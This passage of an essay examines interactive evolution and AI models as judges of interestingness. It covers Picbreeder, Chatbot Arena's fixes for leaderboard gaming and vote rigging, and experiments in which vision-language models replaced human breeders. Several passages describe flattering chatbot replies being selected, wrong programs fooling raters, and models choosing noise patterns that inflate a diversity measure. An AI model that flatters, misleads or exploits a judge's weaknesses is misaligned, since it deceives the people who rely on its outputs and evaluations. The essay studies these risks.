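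By April 2026, the site had adopted some remedies. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies may still test several versions privately, but a score based on votes cast before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also removes a model listed early if the released version differs from the one people judged, and it publishes a list of retired models. These rules make a rating a more accurate record of what voters prefer, but they don't help voters judge better.

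Faked votes are a separate weakness. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper on improving a model's Chatbot Arena ranking by vote rigging. On Picbreeder, a false rating could push a picture onto the front page but couldn't make anyone branch from it.

### Whether breeding by hand would stay safe

Breeding by hand is safer partly because a single session involves so little selection. The breeder also sees every candidate, so a trick that fools them cannot improve out of their sight. Such a trick doesn't raise a score that other people's pictures have to beat, and the person who chooses the result is the one who keeps it.

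Branching weakens the protection that short sessions give, because a picture may be the result of many more choices than one person would make. Individual quirks would partly cancel as a picture moved from one breeder to another, but a bias that most people share would keep pushing in the same direction. The many faces and animals on the site may be a harmless example, since people wanted pictures that looked like faces and animals.

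Short sessions also don't protect against a fault present from the start. A person breeding a chatbot's personality would begin with a language model that can already flatter. If they liked a flattering reply among the 15 on the first screen, they could select it with one click.

Wen and colleagues' results support the same point about things that are hard to check. Their raters approved 29.6% of the wrong programs and more than 40% of the wrong answers before training on human feedback had given the models any chance to adapt to them. Someone who bred programs by running two or three tests on each would face this problem from the first screen, and every wrong program that passed would leave offspring. The programming setup also used two easy tests instead of a learned reward model, so removing the reward model would not by itself remove the danger.

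The protection of choosing for oneself disappears when people breed things to use on others. A person who breeds an advertisement wants it to work on its readers, and may be pleased with one that misleads them. On a site where breeders shared their most effective advertisements and branched from each other's, persuasive techniques would accumulate as faces did on Picbreeder. This is a forecast from how branching works, since nobody described here has run such a site.

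Researchers could test how much protection comes from breeding by hand itself. One group of people would breed answers to factual questions, while a program trained a model on another group's comparisons. Both groups would spend the same amount of time and start from the same model. The researchers could then check both sets of answers against the known correct ones. Hall and Yaman's experiment came closest to this design, but it used pictures, which have no correct answers.

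## Letting an AI model do the choosing

Another way to find out what people contribute to breeding is to replace them and keep the rest of the system. Earle and colleagues kept Picbreeder's networks, mutations and branching but had vision-language models choose the pictures. A model doesn't get bored after 20 generations, so one that chose as well as a person would remove the main limit on interactive evolution. If it chose differently, the pictures might show what people contribute.

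### Picbreeder without visitors

Each session begins with 100 pictures from the shared archive, in five groups of 20: the top-rated, the best recent ones, the most branched, the latest, and a random selection. The model branches from one of these or starts from a random population. The session then runs much as it did for visitors, with the same screens of 15 pictures and the same controls, until the model publishes one picture at the 20th generation. Separate copies of the model, which have seen none of the sessions, rate the published pictures from 1 to 5.

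Ten models worked in parallel on the same archive. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions and produced 2,000 pictures, and Earle and colleagues did six runs for each version of the experiment. The default model was Google's gemini-2.5-pro.

The fixed session length makes the comparison with people less exact. When models could end a session at any point, they published almost at once, often sharing every minor variation of a picture they had already judged good. Earle and colleagues therefore made every session 20 generations long, close to the human average, although human sessions varied widely in length.

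The second is the prompt, which told the models to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". This gave every session the same broad aim, although Earle and colleagues describe their system as having no explicit global objective, and no formula compared the pictures with a target. Picbreeder's visitors had no such instruction and could breed whatever they liked, including spirals.

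The models don't tire, but running them costs money. Earle and colleagues estimate that a run costs about $10,000 if it produces as many pictures as the human archive and lets each model see its whole session. They had spent around $150,000 by the time they published.

### Four measures of an archive

Earle and colleagues thought the human pictures were clearly more varied and evocative, and they chose four measures to try to capture the difference. Three of the measures use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to pictures or text so that similar things get similar numbers.

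Semantic recall measures how well an archive covers common objects. A program finds the picture that best matches each of 1,824 object names, then combines these best matches into one score. Earle and colleagues define the score in terms of distance, which would make lower numbers better, but they treat higher numbers as better, so the published figures are presumably similarities.

Visual coverage measures how much the pictures in an archive differ. The program starts with a random picture and keeps adding whichever picture is least like those already chosen, until it has 100. The score is the largest distance from any picture in the archive to the nearest of the 100. An archive of 2,000 near-copies of 100 pictures would score almost zero, because a high score requires more than 100 pictures that all differ from each other.

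Semantic coverage does the same with captions. Gemini-2.5-pro writes a one-sentence caption for each picture, and the program measures how much the captions differ in meaning. Neither kind of coverage measures how good the pictures are.

Tree balance measures how evenly branching is spread across the family tree of published pictures. It is low when most pictures descend from a few favourites. Branching at random produces the most balanced trees, so a high score isn't a sign of quality.

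| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, a quarter of its steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, no memory of earlier screens | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
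| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

### Repeated favourites

On semantic recall, the measure closest to the prompt's instructions, the default model scored roughly three-quarters of the way from random choice to people. On visual coverage, it did no better than random choice. The models could breed recognisable things, but their archives contained dozens of slight variations on a single form, such as a fox or a fishbone.

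Low tree balance supports the same conclusion. The models kept branching from the same pictures and seldom started from scratch. Earle and colleagues illustrate this with two lines of pictures that both ended in a car. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then the car. The model's line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then the car. This is only one pair, but the human line looks more like the Skull's ancestry, in which the later pictures could not be predicted from the early ones.

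To make the models explore more, Earle and colleagues replaced some of the models' selection steps with random ones. Replacing a quarter raised both kinds of coverage and left semantic recall about the same, though the pictures were less sharp. Replacing half or more lowered recall. The favourites persisted throughout, because the models still chose which pictures to branch from. Tree balance stayed below the human figure even when every step within a session was random.

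Memory had less predictable effects. By default, a model saw the current screen and the previous step. Without the previous step, it often published duplicates. With ten steps it did even worse, and several runs filled up with almost photorealistic soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that a model that can read its earlier reasons takes them as grounds to continue in the same direction. They also suggest that long prompts overwhelm it, but they didn't test the two explanations against each other. When the model saw the whole session, coverage recovered to about the default level, but that prompt also required each published picture to be new, so the cause of the recovery is unclear.

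The results also depend on the model. Gemini-3-pro-preview, which is newer than the default, scored lower on semantic recall and often kept choosing mushrooms. Two smaller Gemini models drifted towards fine-grained abstract patterns, and two open models from the Qwen family produced almost nothing but such patterns.

### A thousand personalities

Picbreeder's visitors had different tastes. Earle and colleagues mention a prolific user who liked plain shapes and straight lines, and others who preferred insects or faces. To imitate this variety, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 short personality descriptions and gave each session one at random. One personality liked images that evoked the smell of campfire smoke, and another was a plumber looking for leaks.

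Ten personalities didn't help. Each tended to stay with its own pictures, and one searching for the red of terracotta clay published a large set of nearly identical red rectangles. With 1,000 personalities, a session was unlikely to come across earlier work by its own personality, so it usually started from a picture bred to another taste. Semantic coverage then reached 0.734, compared with 0.730 for people, a difference well within the margin of error. Semantic recall was almost the same as for people, and visual coverage was closer to the human figure than in any other version.

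By these numbers, the models had nearly caught up. But between 10% and 20% of the pictures in these archives were noisy, mostly grey patterns that didn't look like anything. The other versions had almost none. Earle and colleagues liken these patterns to adversarial attacks, inputs (such as the images that evolution produced to satisfy a classifier) that make a neural network respond to something people can't see.

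These patterns may raise semantic coverage because the captioning model describes every picture, even noise. If it describes one noisy pattern as rippling water and another as fur, the two count as very different. An archive of 2,000 would contain 200 to 400 noisy patterns, and the score depends on only about 100 of the most varied captions, so the noisy patterns could account for much of it. Ordinary noise doesn't have this effect, since random choice scored only 0.692. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning the same picture several times to see whether the description changes. Until somebody does this or recalculates the score without the noisy patterns, it isn't clear how much of the 0.734 they explain.

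No program was trying to raise semantic coverage, so this is not specification gaming in the ordinary sense. The models first had to choose the patterns, and a model told to look for "guilt" or "echo" can claim to find it in static without anything in the session contradicting it. Earle and colleagues think that models playing a role may do this. They also point out that one personality liked bad television reception, which comes close to asking for noise, although the instructions for writing personalities ruled out explicit goals. Either way, breeding seems to have exploited a weakness in the selector's judgement, even with no written score to raise. The same model chose the pictures and wrote the captions that made the archive look varied, so the measure may share the selector's weakness.

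### The case for models as judges of interest

The best-known argument for using a model this way is in *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues, 2023), which predates the Picbreeder experiment. *OMNI* is about programs that keep learning new skills indefinitely and so have to decide what to practise next. Such a program can favour tasks it is getting better at, but it could then spend forever rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Researchers have tried to define novelty with formulas, but programs have exploited the formulas by producing results that differ only superficially. Zhang and colleagues argue that people can recognise what is interesting without defining it, and that large models have absorbed this ability from human writing.

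This is close to the argument for interactive evolution, with a model choosing instead of a person. But the noisy patterns suggest that a search could over-optimise a model's verdict, as it could any other learned score.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The program could practise 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, 90 they considered boring, and 1,023 that were impossible. The boring tasks repeated the interesting ones with a number attached, such as collecting five pieces of wood. Given the tasks the program already did well, GPT-3 predicted which others people would find interesting. The program then became 1,000 times less likely to practise the rest.

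| Tasks learned in Crafter | All tasks | Interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice guided by progress and GPT-3 | 82 | 14 |
| Practice guided by progress alone | 55 | 9 |
| Practice chosen at random | 4 | 3 |

The guided program learned more tasks overall even though it mostly skipped the boring ones, presumably because its skills carried over to them. It did almost as well as a program that used a perfect "oracle" in place of GPT-3. Similar gains appeared in a second simulated world. In a third, a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks itself and wrote the code that checked whether the program had completed them.

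These experiments show that a model can spot repetition and that avoiding repetition speeds up learning. They are weaker evidence of what people find interesting, because agreement with the oracle means agreement with Zhang and colleagues' definition of a boring task.

A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model compare each newly invented task with the most similar ones in an archive and decide whether it is new in an interesting way. Earle and colleagues' duplicates show why such a check could be useful. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025), one model proposes new targets after seeing how a simulation has developed. One version of the method produced more visual novelty, and another produced sequences that were easier to interpret.

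### How often models and people choose alike

Gangloff (*What makes a theorem interesting?*, 2026) objects that researchers use AI models as judges without knowing whether the models' judgments match what people value. Gangloff tested this on theorems that mathematicians had marked as main results, put on lists or given names. A language model rated how significant each theorem was, and a simple statistical formula also predicted significance from features such as the length of the statement and the proof.

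The formula ranked a theorem marked as a main result above one that wasn't 78% of the time. The model did so 76% of the time when given only the theorems' statements, and the two combined did so 81% of the time. When the model was also given the proofs, it matched the formula on main results and named theorems and did better on curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems. Gangloff attributes that lead to the model's knowledge of results that people already teach and survey. Such knowledge would help much less in a search for something nobody has seen before.

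The results for pictures are less favourable. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) showed GPT-4o and groups of five people 2,500 pairs of everyday photographs and asked which was more interesting. For 36% of pairs, GPT-4o chose the second photograph in both orders. On the remaining pairs, it agreed with the majority of people 66% of the time, or 74% when at least four of the five people agreed. Each person earned one cent per answer, so some of the disagreement may come from careless clicking.

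The position of a picture matters even more on a crowded screen. In *Evolution & Foundation*, Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini do the choosing in Mutator, a 1989 program in which an artist breeds three-dimensional forms by choosing among 16 at a time. Gemini favoured the forms that came first and sometimes seemed to ignore the last ones. Changing the prompt did not remove the bias when there were more than two forms, so Banarse and colleagues had Gemini compare them in pairs. Earle and colleagues showed their models 15 pictures at once. They used a later Gemini model, which may not have the same bias, but if it does, some of the apparent favourites may have been chosen for their position on the screen.

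Banarse and colleagues gave Gemini targets, such as a chicken or a diatom (a microscopic alga with a glassy, porous shell). Each run involved 1,600 comparisons over 200 generations, far more than an artist would make. A search with a fixed target can evidently still get stuck when a model replaces the formula. For example, runs aimed at a diatom often got stuck on forms like sea urchins, because Gemini kept choosing spiky shapes that had the right symmetry and plenty of detail. One run escaped and produced a convincing diatom.

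*An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) compared an AI model with people in the same breeding program. The program bred simulated soft robots, made of blocks, for how "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly" they moved. For each choice, the AI model or person saw snapshots of two robots and picked one. Nine students each made 600 choices over 20 generations, starting from the same robots as the AI model.

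In the first generation, the model and the students picked the same robot 43% of the time for "adorably", 62% for "weirdly" and 56% for "solemnly". Chance agreement would be 50%, and with 90 comparisons per word, only the figure for "weirdly" clearly differs from it. The final robots were still broadly alike. Both the model and the students bred weird robots whose bodies spread wide and solemn ones that were nearly square, although the model's were often hollow and the students preferred solid ones. Agreement on individual choices may therefore be a poor predictor of which robots breeding produces. Miyazaki and colleagues judged the similarity partly by eye, with only three runs per word. Most of the students found the repeated choices a burden, and their concentration tended to fall.

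Models also vary less than people do. GPT-4o gave nearly the same answer every time it was shown the same pair of photographs, whereas four out of five people agreed on only 56% of pairs. Telling it to answer as a man or woman of a certain age from a certain continent changed none of its answers in the 116 pairs that Abdullahu and Grabner could compare. The personalities used by Earle and colleagues had more effect, probably because a description such as "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay" is almost an instruction. In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), language models partly agreed with people about which maths problems were interesting, but only one came close to matching the spread of people's ratings.

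### What people added

The models and the people used nearly the same breeding program, so the differences between the archives probably come mostly from the choosers. The models came close to people at producing recognisable things, but not at moving on from those to different ones. Giving the models personalities narrowed the gap in variety, which suggests that Picbreeder benefited from having many people with different tastes as well as from each person's judgement.

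The experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from taste, though. People could stop when they had something they liked, browse the whole site and ignore real-world objects. The human archive was also produced only once, so there are no repeats to show how much another group's pictures would vary. Its first pictures came from the site's researchers, who knew how the networks behaved.

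No new visitors took part either, and nobody asked people to compare the two archives without knowing which was which. Earle and colleagues judged the human pictures to be better based on their own impression and on measures they chose to reflect it. Most of those measures depend on other models. Earle and colleagues call for studies with people as judges or users.

Earle and colleagues also repeated a test that Kumar and colleagues had run on the human-bred Skull, in which they varied a network's weights one at a time. They used a skull bred by gemini-2.5-flash-lite, one of the smaller models. Most of the altered pictures still looked like skulls, which was not true of the Skull copy trained by gradient descent. But no single weight opened the mouth or made the skull wink, as some weights did in the human-bred network. The test covered only one model-bred skull, which was cruder than the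 original. NEAT grew both of the bred networks, so their smoother changes may be due more to the algorithm than to who was choosing.
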